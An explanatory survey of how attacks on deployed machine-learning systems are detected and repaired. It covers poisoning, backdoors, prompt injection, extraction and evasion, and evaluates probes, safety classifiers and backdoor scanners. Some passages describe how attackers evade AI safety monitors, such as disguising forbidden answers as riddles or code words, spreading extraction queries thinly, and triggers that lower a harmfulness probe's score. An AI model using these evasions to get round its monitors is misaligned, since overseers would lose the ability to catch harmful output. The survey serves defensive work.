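# Anomaly detection for diagnosing and repairing attacks on deployed machine-learning systems

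## Deployed models, the attacks on them and the alerts that monitoring raises

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that depart from an established pattern of normal behaviour. Banks apply it to card payments and network operators apply it to traffic. Operators of machine-learning systems now apply it to the models they run: they watch the inputs that users send, the outputs that come back, the activity inside the model and the files that hold it. Some of what they find is drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation the model learned, with no attacker involved. Some of it is attack, where somebody tampers with the model, its data or its inputs on purpose. (A criminal who uses a chatbot to write phishing mail is attacking somebody else, and that is a different problem.)

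### A model and the system around it

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function whose parameters come from data. A credit-scoring model, for instance, is a long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an applicant's details. The deployed system also includes the data pipelines that feed the model, the software that serves it, and any document stores and tools that go with it. Often one organisation, the provider, builds and hosts the model, and another, the deployer, uses it in its own product.

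In their review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed and colleagues divide a deployed machine-learning system into five layers. A refund request sent to a shop's automated assistant passes through all five. The preprocessing layer cleans the message and joins it to the customer's account record. The inference layer turns this input into an output, using the model and, in a system with retrieval, a step that fetches the shop's refund policy. The agentic layer exists only where a language model plans steps, keeps a memory or calls tools, and in this example it issues the payment. The serving infrastructure beneath these layers consists of computers, storage and networks. The application and business layer is the customer-service process that uses the result, and it is where a wrongly paid refund causes a financial loss.

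A fault in one layer often becomes visible only in another. A corrupted account record looks like a bad answer from the model, and an acceptable final answer can hide an unsafe tool call made along the way. Monitoring rarely covers both the layer where a fault starts and the layer where it appears. None of the 94 sources covers all five layers, only eight cover four, and inference gets most of the attention. An operator who gets an alert about strange outputs may well have no records from the layer where the fault began.

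### The attacks and where their traces lie

Attacks are usually sorted by when they happen. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks on training from attacks on deployed models. Which part of the system the attacker touched matters just as much to someone investigating an incident, because that is where the evidence will be.

Evasion means crafting an input at run time so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For example, researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Evasion does not change the model or its training data, so the main trace is the altered input, which may look ordinary to a person. The query log may hold another trace, because an attacker who cannot inspect the model may have to probe it, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries using recent techniques,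 according to NIST. But an attacker can also build a substitute model, craft the input against it, and then send that input to the real target, which leaves only one unremarkable query in the log.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, describes an experiment on a model that recommends doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. Malicious samples at a poisoning rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The evidence is in the training records and, in a form much harder to read, in the trained model's parameters. The patients whose doses changed were ordinary, so a monitor that checks for strange inputs would not detect the attack.

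Sources define "poisoning" differently. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes to NIST a definition that covers samples injected into training or inference data, but NIST's own account of predictive systems places poisoning in the training stage. The narrower sense is more useful for repair because a trained model keeps the effect of a poisoned record even after the record is deleted, whereas an operator can simply delete a planted document.

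A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In one demonstration, a classifier for US street signs labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign only when it carried a particular sticker. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning training records or by controlling the training code or the model's parameters. The attack leaves traces in the trained model and in the triggered input, so both are present only when somebody uses the trigger. Until then, the model performs well on ordinary test data, including data the buyer has held back for checking.

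Prompt injection is specific to language models. The attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions, either by typing the text directly or by hiding it in material the model will read. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, has a separate entry for the indirect version, in which somebody plants malicious content where an assistant will look and the assistant discloses restricted information. The attack does not change the model's parameters. An investigator needs the full text that went into the model, including any fetched documents, and the record of any tool calls that followed.

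Retrieval poisoning plants text in the store from which a language-model system fetches supporting documents. For example, a dishonest contractor might edit a company's internal wiki so that its help-desk assistant gives out the wrong bank account for supplier payments. The planted text may be a false fact, as in this example, or an instruction, which makes the attack a prompt injection as well. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, treats poisoning a knowledge base as a way to deliver an injection. The planted text stays in the store across conversations, where it remains both evidence of the attack and a danger until somebody removes it.

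In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour by collecting its answers to many queries. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who used 1,150 queries to recover a credit-risk model hosted on the BigML platform in ten minutes. The only evidence is the pattern across queries in the query log, because each query could have come from a paying customer. The attack doesn't change the original model, so there is nothing in it to repair.

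Finally, an attacker can swap the model file for another one. Developers commonly download trained models from public collections, and publishers can post a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, with each model. Researchers who checked a collection for the Caffe framework found one model whose hash did not match the published value and 22 models with no hash. Swapping the file is the only attack in the list that an exact comparison can reveal, without statistics. But a mismatch proves only that the file differs from the one the publisher hashed, which could also result from a careless update.

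These labels overlap. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticizes NIST's index for listing identical attacks under different objectives, as indirect prompt injection and as misaligned outputs, and for giving model poisoning three separate identifiers. CoSAI classifies a car's misreading of a road sign as a data incident if somebody altered the sensor data, and as a model incident if somebody put tape on the sign. Two responders can correctly give one event different names, which is a reason to ask what the attacker tampered with before arguing about the category.

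Ordinary security logs are of limited help in detecting these attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues judge that seven of the eleven kinds of attack in the 2019 taxonomy, including evasion, poisoning and extraction, violate no traditional rule of access or authorisation. The attacker logs in with a valid account and sends data of the permitted type. Operators therefore have no forbidden act to detect, so they look for unusual activity instead.

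### From a score to an alert

Suppose a lender hosts a credit-risk model like the one above and worries about extraction. The operator spends a month counting how many queries each active account sends in ten minutes. The average is 40, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) of 15. Those figures are the baseline, the description of normal behaviour. The anomaly score of any new ten-minute window is its distance from the baseline, measured in standard deviations:

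score = (queries in the window − 40) / 15

The operator sets the threshold at a score of 4, which corresponds to 100 queries in a ten-minute window. Any window that scores higher raises an alert. An attacker who sends 1,150 queries in one window scores 74 and triggers an alert, but so does a customer who uploads a backlog of 400 loan applications and scores 24. If the attacker spreads the same 1,150 queries evenly over a day, each window holds about eight, which is fewer than the average customer sends. The score is then −2.1, and no alert is raised.

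To measure how well the monitor works, the operator tests it on windows already known to be harmless or to contain an attack. Suppose there are 1,000 harmless windows and 20 windows of staged extraction. If 15 of the staged windows raise alerts, the detection rate, the share of attacks that raise an alert, is 75%. If 10 of the harmless windows raise alerts, the false-positive rate, the share of harmless observations that raise an alert, is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 2 might catch 17 of the 20 staged windows but flag 40 of the 1,000 harmless ones, for rates of 85% and 4%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. What a single alert means also depends on other things, above all how common attacks are.

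The baseline needs checking as much as the threshold does. If business picks up and the average account starts sending 85 queries, the typical harmless window scores 3, and a slightly busy one raises an alert because of drift, without any attack. The opposite failure, a missed attack, is worse. It can happen if someone was already extracting the model during the month of counting, because that traffic was then counted as normal. Naveed and colleagues point out that the same measurement can lead to different operational conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. They also found that people still do much of the work of choosing both, while detection and alerting are largely automated.

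Query counts are among the simplest things to score. Other detectors score the input, the model's confidence or its internal activity, but they use the same process of baseline, score, threshold and alert.

### From an alert to a repair

In ordinary software, an investigation can end at a particular place in the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft paper on industry practice, gives the example of the CodeRed worm of July 2001, which got into Microsoft's web server through an error in a single line. An engineer can correct a line like that and ship the fix to everyone.

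The poisoned warfarin model has no such faulty line of code. The code correctly multiplies an applicant's or a patient's details by the parameters. The fault is in the parameter values, which were set jointly by training on all the data, good and bad records together, so nobody can read down the list and point to the wrong number. The fault doesn't crash the system either. Naveed and colleagues note that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality or safety of its predictions deteriorates. To change the model's behaviour, an engineer has to change the data and retrain, alter the parameters, put a filter around the model or go back to an older version, and any of these may disturb behaviour that was fine before. These difficulties apply most to poisoning, backdoors and evasion, whereas an engineer can fix a swapped file by installing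 the right one.

Getting from an alert to a repair therefore depends on four assumptions, any of which can be false while the others are true: attacks look abnormal, the abnormality indicates a cause, the cause indicates a remedy, and the operator can check that the remedy worked.

The slow extraction described above is a counterexample to the claim that attacks look abnormal. Evasion also weakens the claim, since the attacker tries to keep the altered input close to a genuine one. Tracing an abnormality to its root cause across the components of a system is the challenge practitioners report most often in the review by Naveed and colleagues, raised in 31 of the 94 sources. The responses they found were mainly automatic blocking of unacceptable content and automated retraining, which usually execute a predefined action whatever the cause. Retraining could be unhelpful after a poisoning attack,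 because using the same data would reproduce the fault.

For a 2020 Microsoft paper, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently counting three government bodies that gave no usable answer.) One analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware. Siva Kumar and colleagues also found few answers to the questions a responder would face after an attack. The responder would need to know which artefacts to examine: the model file, the queries it scored, the training data, the architecture, the telemetry, the hardware, or every application on the affected machine. They would also need to know how to collect those artefacts when the model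 runs on a phone or belongs to a cloud provider, and whether a compromised model can be quarantined when other systems depend on its outputs.

The paper's example of repair is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with Twitter users. Microsoft suspended it after some of them corrupted it. Suspension may not be possible for a model already installed on devices in the field. According to the paper, there was also no clear way to show both that a patched model performs as well as the old one and that it no longer has the old weakness. This is partly because adversarial inputs made for one model tend to work on others, a property called transferability, so a newly trained replacement may be vulnerable to the same attack. NIST also describes a history of published defences that passed tests against relatively weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. It asks for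 evaluation against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence.

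## What each kind of detector measures

The lender's monitor in the extraction example only counted queries. Other detectors examine the content of the queries, the model's internal activity, its outputs or the model file. Each kind points to different attacks and can raise false alarms for different reasons.

### The distribution of inputs

One way to score the content of an input is to measure its distance from the training data. The monitor first turns the input into features, numbers that describe it, such as an applicant's income or the values a network computes in one of its layers. It then measures how far those numbers lie from their training averages. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for features that normally rise and fall together:

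D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of features, μ is the list of their averages, and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair varies together. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.9 in the lender's data. An applicant who is two standard deviations above average on both features gets a score of about 2.1. An applicant who is two above on income and two below on loan size gets 8.9, although neither value is more unusual on its own. The second applicant could be someone probing the model with made-up applications, or a wealthy person who wants a small loan.

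A large distance suggests evasion or crude probing, but a new group of customers, a dirty camera lens or a pipeline that has started recording income in another currency produces the same score. Distance is also a poor guide to extraction, because it is calculated for one query at a time.

Two-sample tests deal with this by comparing a whole batch of inputs with a batch known to be harmless. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, applied one such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to queries sent to language models. They convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A function called a kernel then gives each pair of queries a similarity, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. For a reference batch X and a new window Y, the score is:

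MMD² = average similarity within X + average similarity within Y − 2 × average similarity between X and Y

If both batches come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. If the averages are 0.60 within X, 0.70 within Y and 0.55 between them, the score is 0.20. To set the threshold without needing examples of attacks, Liu and colleagues compare harmless batches with one another many times and take the 95th percentile of the scores.

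With windows of 1,500 queries, the test flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window that consisted entirely of extraction queries. It flagged 93.7% of the windows in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% of those in which 5% did, or 75 queries. The Mahalanobis distance flagged 70.5% of the windows with 5% attacker queries, but also 14.2% of the harmless ones.

The 0.3% is probably optimistic because Liu and colleagues drew their harmless test windows from the same datasets as the reference batches, so drift couldn't raise the scores. A product launch that brings in a thousand users with new questions would shift the distribution much as an extraction does. An alert also applies to the whole window and doesn't identify the account or queries responsible.

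### Sequences of queries from one client

Attackers who need many answers from a model often send similar queries, and some detectors score that similarity. *PRADA* (2018) deals with extraction attacks that use synthetic queries. The attacker starts with a few real images, trains a rough copy of the target model on the labels the target gives them, and uses the copy to alter the images so that they move towards the boundary between two classes. The attacker then has the target label the altered images and repeats the cycle. In one version, each round doubles the number of images, so 100 images of handwritten digits become 102,400 after ten rounds.

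The manufactured queries improve both the copy and the attacks built on it. In one of the paper's attacks, the copy reached an agreement score of 82.9% with the original model using real digits alone, and 102,400 queries raised this to 97.9%. Inputs crafted on the copy then made the original give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice 39.3% of the time, up from 6.5%.

An image made by slightly altering an earlier one is close to it, which gives the distances between a client's queries an unusual distribution. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a later defence against model stealing, PRADA uses the Shapiro–Wilk statistic to measure how closely those distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The statistic is at most 1, and a low value raises an alert. This works when the attacker mixes real and manufactured images. *D-ADD* found it unsuitable for attacks such as KnockoffNets, which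 sends natural images from another dataset, because the distances between those images are similar to those between honest users' queries.

Liu and colleagues also tested an adapted version of PRADA on their language-model queries. It flagged 7.3% of harmless windows, 77.8% of pure attack windows, and only 18.9% of windows in which one in twenty queries was an attack. The test was hard for PRADA because it was designed for image classifiers and the query history of one account.

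*Blacklight* (2020) detects evasion attacks that work by trial and error. The attacker repeatedly submits an image with small edits and checks how the model's output changes, so the query stream contains many nearly identical images. Blacklight hashes many randomised samples from each image and stores the set of hashes as a fingerprint. Two images that differ in a few places still share most of these hashes, whereas an ordinary hash of the whole image changes completely when one pixel changes. The score is the number of hashes a query shares with an earlier one, and Blacklight raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold.

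Legitimate use can produce both signals. A developer's test script can produce the odd distances that PRADA measures. Consecutive video frames, repeated photographs of one document and an app that resends requests after a timeout all produce near-duplicates. If an attacker spreads queries over several accounts, each per-client history contains only some of them, but a shared store of fingerprints can still match queries from different accounts.

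### Activations inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a small classifier trained on those lists. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

In this formula, x is the list of activations, the weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion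 operations per token.

Combining thousands of token scores into one score for a prompt is harder. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains an attack of 100 tokens. If each attack token scores +5 and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 average for a prompt with no attack.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a request counts as evasion, or a jailbreak, when its wording gets it past the model's training to refuse. A probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks within very long prompts. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixes this, but then a stray high score on any of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a long harmless prompt can cause a false alarm.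 One such probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this probe with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Averaging probe | Window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
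|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
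| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

These figures depend on how Kramár and colleagues weighted errors when setting thresholds. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, and gave less weight to false alarms on security questions. The window probe is about as accurate overall as the language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it does much worse on attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

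Anthropic's system is also a cascade. A probe scores each exchange while the model is still writing its answer, and the score is smoothed over successive tokens so that a single spike doesn't stop a harmless reply. If the score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on everything.

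Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the system's first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but this comparison overstates the drop in false alarms. Their own build of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the single classifier, which takes more compute, refused 0.038%, less than the new system. (A refusal rate includes any real attacks, so it isn't quite a false-positive rate.) The result on attacks is stronger. Over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. These figures give a rate of discovery per attempt rather than the share of attacks detected, which the Gemini test sets do measure.

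Engineers can also detect a backdoor trigger from a model's activations, at least if they already have examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models in which a fixed trigger makes the text switch from English to French or German. Features extracted from the activations separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch, so accurate detection doesn't show which part of the model an engineer would have to change.

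A probe trained on harmful requests in general may not help detect a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt moved its activations towards those of harmless prompts. A harmfulness probe could therefore give the triggered prompt a low score.

When a probe raises an alert, an investigator can tell little from the score about who supplied the text. A user's jailbreak, an instruction hidden in a fetched document and a security teacher's homework question can all score high. But the window probe also identifies the highest-scoring passage, and the investigator can look up where it came from.

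### Outputs and actions

An output classifier scores what the model produces. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, one language model scores the incoming prompt and another scores the answer as it streams out, stopping it if the score exceeds a threshold. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples written to follow a list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier doesn't rely on information about how the attacker got through, so it is useful against new jailbreaks, but its alert doesn't show whether the cause was a jailbreak, a prompt injection, a backdoor, poisoned training data or a mistake by the classifier.

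Cunningham and colleagues show that attackers can evade a classifier that scores only the answer. An attacker can have the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, or answer in riddles, so that only a reader with the prompt can understand the text. An attacker can also scatter a forbidden question across a program and have the model reassemble it. To counter these attacks, they scored the prompt and the answer together. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against separate prompt and answer classifiers and two in 226,000 against the combined one, about half the rate. The comparison is uncertain because two is a small count and the systems guarded different models. The combined classifier also took 50% more compute to run.

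Disguising an answer also lowers its quality. Two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% respectively. A drop in the quality of answers to one account could therefore be another, weaker sign of an attack, although a confused user would cause it too.

Token use is easier to measure. Suppose the shop's refund assistant normally spends 1,200 tokens on a request, with a standard deviation of 300. A request that uses 6,000 tokens scores (6,000 − 1,200) / 300 = 16. Injected instructions may have given the assistant a different task, or someone may be drawing out long answers to train a copy of it. The customer may also have attached a forty-page warranty, or the payment tool may have failed and the assistant kept retrying. The total can't distinguish these cases, but token counts for each step can at least show which part of the run grew.

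For systems that act, the tool-call trace is the richer record. It lists each tool the model called, with the arguments, results and order. Some checks on it are plain rules, such as an alert on any refund larger than the purchase. Others score how rare a step is. If 2,000 of 10,000 harmless sessions contain a payment straight after the refund policy is fetched, the surprise of that step, −log₂ of its frequency, is 2.3. If only one session contains an export of the customer list at that point, the surprise is 13.3. Naveed and colleagues list problems that can be visible in a trace but not in the final answer: loops, needless calls, invalid arguments, unfinished tasks and correct answers reached through unsafe actions. In systems with retrieval, they recommend measuring the quality of fetched documents separately from that of the answer, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a poor answer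 came from bad documents or from the model's use of good ones.

An unusual tool call is a strong hint of prompt injection if the assistant had just read an outside document, but a planning mistake or a feature the shop released that morning can produce the same pattern. There is also less evidence for these monitors than for probes. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' claims.

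### The model itself

The remaining detectors don't need traffic. An operator can detect a swapped model file by computing the installed file's hash and comparing it with the published value. This check won't detect a backdoor introduced during training, because the backdoored model will match its published hash.

Microsoft distinguishes two threats in a downloaded model. The first is malware in the model file, which runs as soon as somebody loads it. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. The second is a backdoor in the model's parameters, which malware scanners can't detect because it contains no malicious code. Detecting a backdoor means searching for an input that makes the model misbehave.

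Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, carries out this search one label at a time. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign the label to every image. Two quantities describe the patch: a mask m, which sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. The altered image is (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. An optimisation procedure then adjusts m and Δ to make this sum as small as possible:

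classification error for the chosen label + λ × size of m

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on large patches. Making a clean model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign takes a large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's target label, so a patch about the size of the attacker's sticker is enough, and the reconstructed trigger for that label is much smaller than the rest.

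To decide what counts as much smaller, the method uses an outlier index:

index = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. For example, a model with ten labels might have reconstructed trigger sizes of 98, 102, 95, 105, 100, 97, 103, 99, 101 and 20. The median is 99.5. The sorted distances from it are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 79.5, so the MAD is 2.5. The label with size 20 scores 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5), or about 21, against a cut-off of 2. The next most unusual label, with size 105, scores about 1.5.

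The outlier hardly changes the median or the MAD, which is why they matter here, but it inflates the standard deviation. The same ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 24, so the suspicious label would be only three standard deviations from the mean.

The figures for real models are less extreme. In a traffic-sign classifier with a planted backdoor, the infected label needed a trigger of size 16, compared with a median of 64, which gives an index of about 3.7. All six infected models in the original experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. A face-recognition model with 1,283 labels produced 23 false flags alongside the true one. A similar number would be expected under a bell curve, where about 2.3% of values, or 29 of 1,283 labels, fall more than two standard deviations below the middle. The search on that model took 5.2 hours. Language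 models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens and produce sequences of them, so trying every possible output this way is not feasible.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper, get round this by making the language model leak its own trigger. Models memorise some of their training text, and the poisoned examples turn out to be among the best memorised. The scanner feeds the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. It groups the outputs and collects the character strings that recur in the largest group. It then places each candidate string before some ordinary questions and scores three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with real triggers:

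- the rest of the prompt pays almost no attention to the trigger, in the technical sense of the weights with which a model combines tokens;
- the output becomes much more predictable;
- the words the model would otherwise have produced become improbable.

Finally, the scanner runs the ten best candidates on further questions and classifies the model as backdoored if any of them changes the output enough.

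The scanner found 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed hostile sentence after a trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to match the original exactly. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and the neuron-pruning study also found that words other than the original trigger worked.

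The method needs the model files, so it suits a company that downloads a model better than one that uses a model through a provider's interface. Bullwinkel and colleagues also restrict it mainly to fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage assumption on a backdoor with no fixed trigger string, which responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free samples from the model related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The experiment used one sampling setting and outputs of only 30 tokens, and it did not test the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's success depends on triggers that recur word for word.

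A reconstructed trigger is strong evidence of hidden behaviour but weak evidence of malice, because the scanner would give the same result if a careless engineer had included a contaminated dataset or the model's maker had planted a secret phrase to prove ownership. Neither kind of search covers poisoning without a trigger, as in the warfarin model.

The table sets out, for each signal, the causes to consider and the evidence to save first.

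| Signal | Likely causes | Next piece of evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| One input lies far from the training data | Evasion; a new kind of customer; a faulty sensor or pipeline | The raw input and its form after preprocessing |
| A window of queries differs from the reference | Extraction; drift; a product launch | Queries broken down by account, with dates of recent launches |
| One client's queries have odd distances between them | Extraction with manufactured inputs; automated testing | The client's full query history, in order |
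| Many queries are nearly identical | Evasion by trial and error; video frames; resent requests | The differences between matched queries, and the answers to each |
| A probe score is high | Jailbreak; prompt injection; a legitimate question on a sensitive subject | The highest-scoring passage and its origin |
| The output is forbidden | Jailbreak; prompt injection; backdoor; poisoned training data; classifier error | Everything that was in the model's context, including fetched documents |
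| Token use jumps | A long document; failed tool calls; injected instructions; extraction | Token counts for each step of the run |
| A tool call is rare or breaks a rule | Prompt injection; a planning mistake; a new feature | The call's arguments and the text the model received just before it |
| The file hash doesn't match | A swapped file; an unrecorded update; a damaged download | The installed file, the publisher's copy and the release log |
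| A search reconstructs a trigger | A deliberate backdoor; contaminated data; an ownership mark; a false alarm | Outputs with and without the trigger, from this model and an earlier version |

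## What an alert proves, and what silence proves

An alert shows that an observation is unusual by one detector's measure. The probability that it is an attack also depends on how common attacks are, which no detector measures.

### How many alerts are real

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real from three numbers: the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f, and the base rate π, which is the share of all observations that really are attacks. Attacks that raise an alert make up a share πd of all observations. Harmless observations that raise one make up a share (1 − π)f. So:

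P(attack, given an alert) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them malicious. Its monitor flags 95% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On a typical day it raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so 0.94% of its alerts (95 / 10,095) are real.

Raising the detection rate barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if the monitor caught every attack, only 100 of its 10,100 alerts would be real, or 0.99%. Lowering the false-positive rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, roughly a hundredth of its present rate. Deployed detectors can flag a larger share of harmless requests than this hypothetical one. The window probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would mean 70,000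 false alerts a day in this example.

If the same monitor ran on a service under heavy attack, where 1% of the 10 million requests were malicious, it would raise 95,000 true alerts and 9,900 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be real. To work out how likely an alert is to be real, an operator therefore needs to know how common attacks are, as well as the vendor's detection and false-positive rates.

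### Adding a second check

The usual remedy is to run a slower or more expensive check on whatever the monitor flags. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, the number of attacks for each harmless request. Each check multiplies the odds by its own d / f:

odds after the check = odds before × d / f

The service starts with odds of an attack of 1 to 99,999. An alert from the monitor multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950, to about 1 to 105. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of true alerts and 1% of false ones. Passing that check multiplies the odds by another 90, to about 0.855 to 1, a probability of 46%. Each day, 85.5 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, but the system now misses 14.5 attacks instead of five.

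This calculation assumes that the two checks make their errors independently. The second check must pass only 1% of the harmless requests *that the monitor has already flagged*, but its makers probably measured the 1% on ordinary harmless traffic, which flagged requests don't represent. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 false alerts come from customers trying a new product, and the second check passes half of them because they are unusual. If it passes 1% of the other 9,000, then 500 + 90 = 590 false alerts remain, and the share of alerts that are real falls from 46% to 13%.

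Two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes if they share training examples, or if both respond to the subject of a request rather than its purpose. For example, both a small probe and a large language model can wrongly flag a security teacher's homework question. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, but this may not hold for other pairs. An operator with a different pair would have to run the second detector on a sample of the first one's false alerts and count how many it also flags.

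A check that uses a different kind of evidence is more likely to be independent. Suppose the 10 million requests come from about a million accounts, ten from each, except for one account that sends all 100 malicious requests. If false alerts occur at random, an ordinary account has about a one in eight million chance of triggering three or more in a day, so this would happen about once every eight days across all the accounts. The attacker's account would trigger about 95. A rule that waits for three alerts from one account would therefore remove nearly all the false ones. In practice, false alerts don't occur at random, since a customer whose software formats requests oddly may trigger the monitor every time. The rule also fails if the attacker sends one request from each of 100 accounts.

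### Drift, launches and faults

Many false alerts come from real changes in the data that have legitimate causes. If the lender starts offering loans to students, or falling interest rates bring in homeowners who want to refinance, the distance score rises just as it would for a faulty pipeline or fake applications.

Naveed and colleagues list other non-malicious causes: failed upstream services, worsening data quality, and changes to models or surrounding applications that cause unexpected interactions and feedback loops. Software faults can also look like tampering to outside observers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic traced weeks of degraded answers from Claude to infrastructure bugs.

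Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and attacked them to find weaknesses. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they explain that a learned model is uncertain even when it works properly, so a defender who sees strange behaviour can't easily tell whether the model is receiving new but genuine input or is under attack.

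Earlier research on detecting shifts in data treated attacks as one kind of shift among several. In *Failing Loudly* (2019), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton reduced each image to a short list of numbers and used two-sample tests to compare new images with a reference set. They tried the tests on noisy images, rotated images, changed class proportions and adversarially altered images. The tests worked best when an already trained classifier produced the numbers. They also trained a second classifier to tell new images from reference images, and looked at the examples it separated most confidently. Those examples help a person see what has changed, but the person must still work out why.

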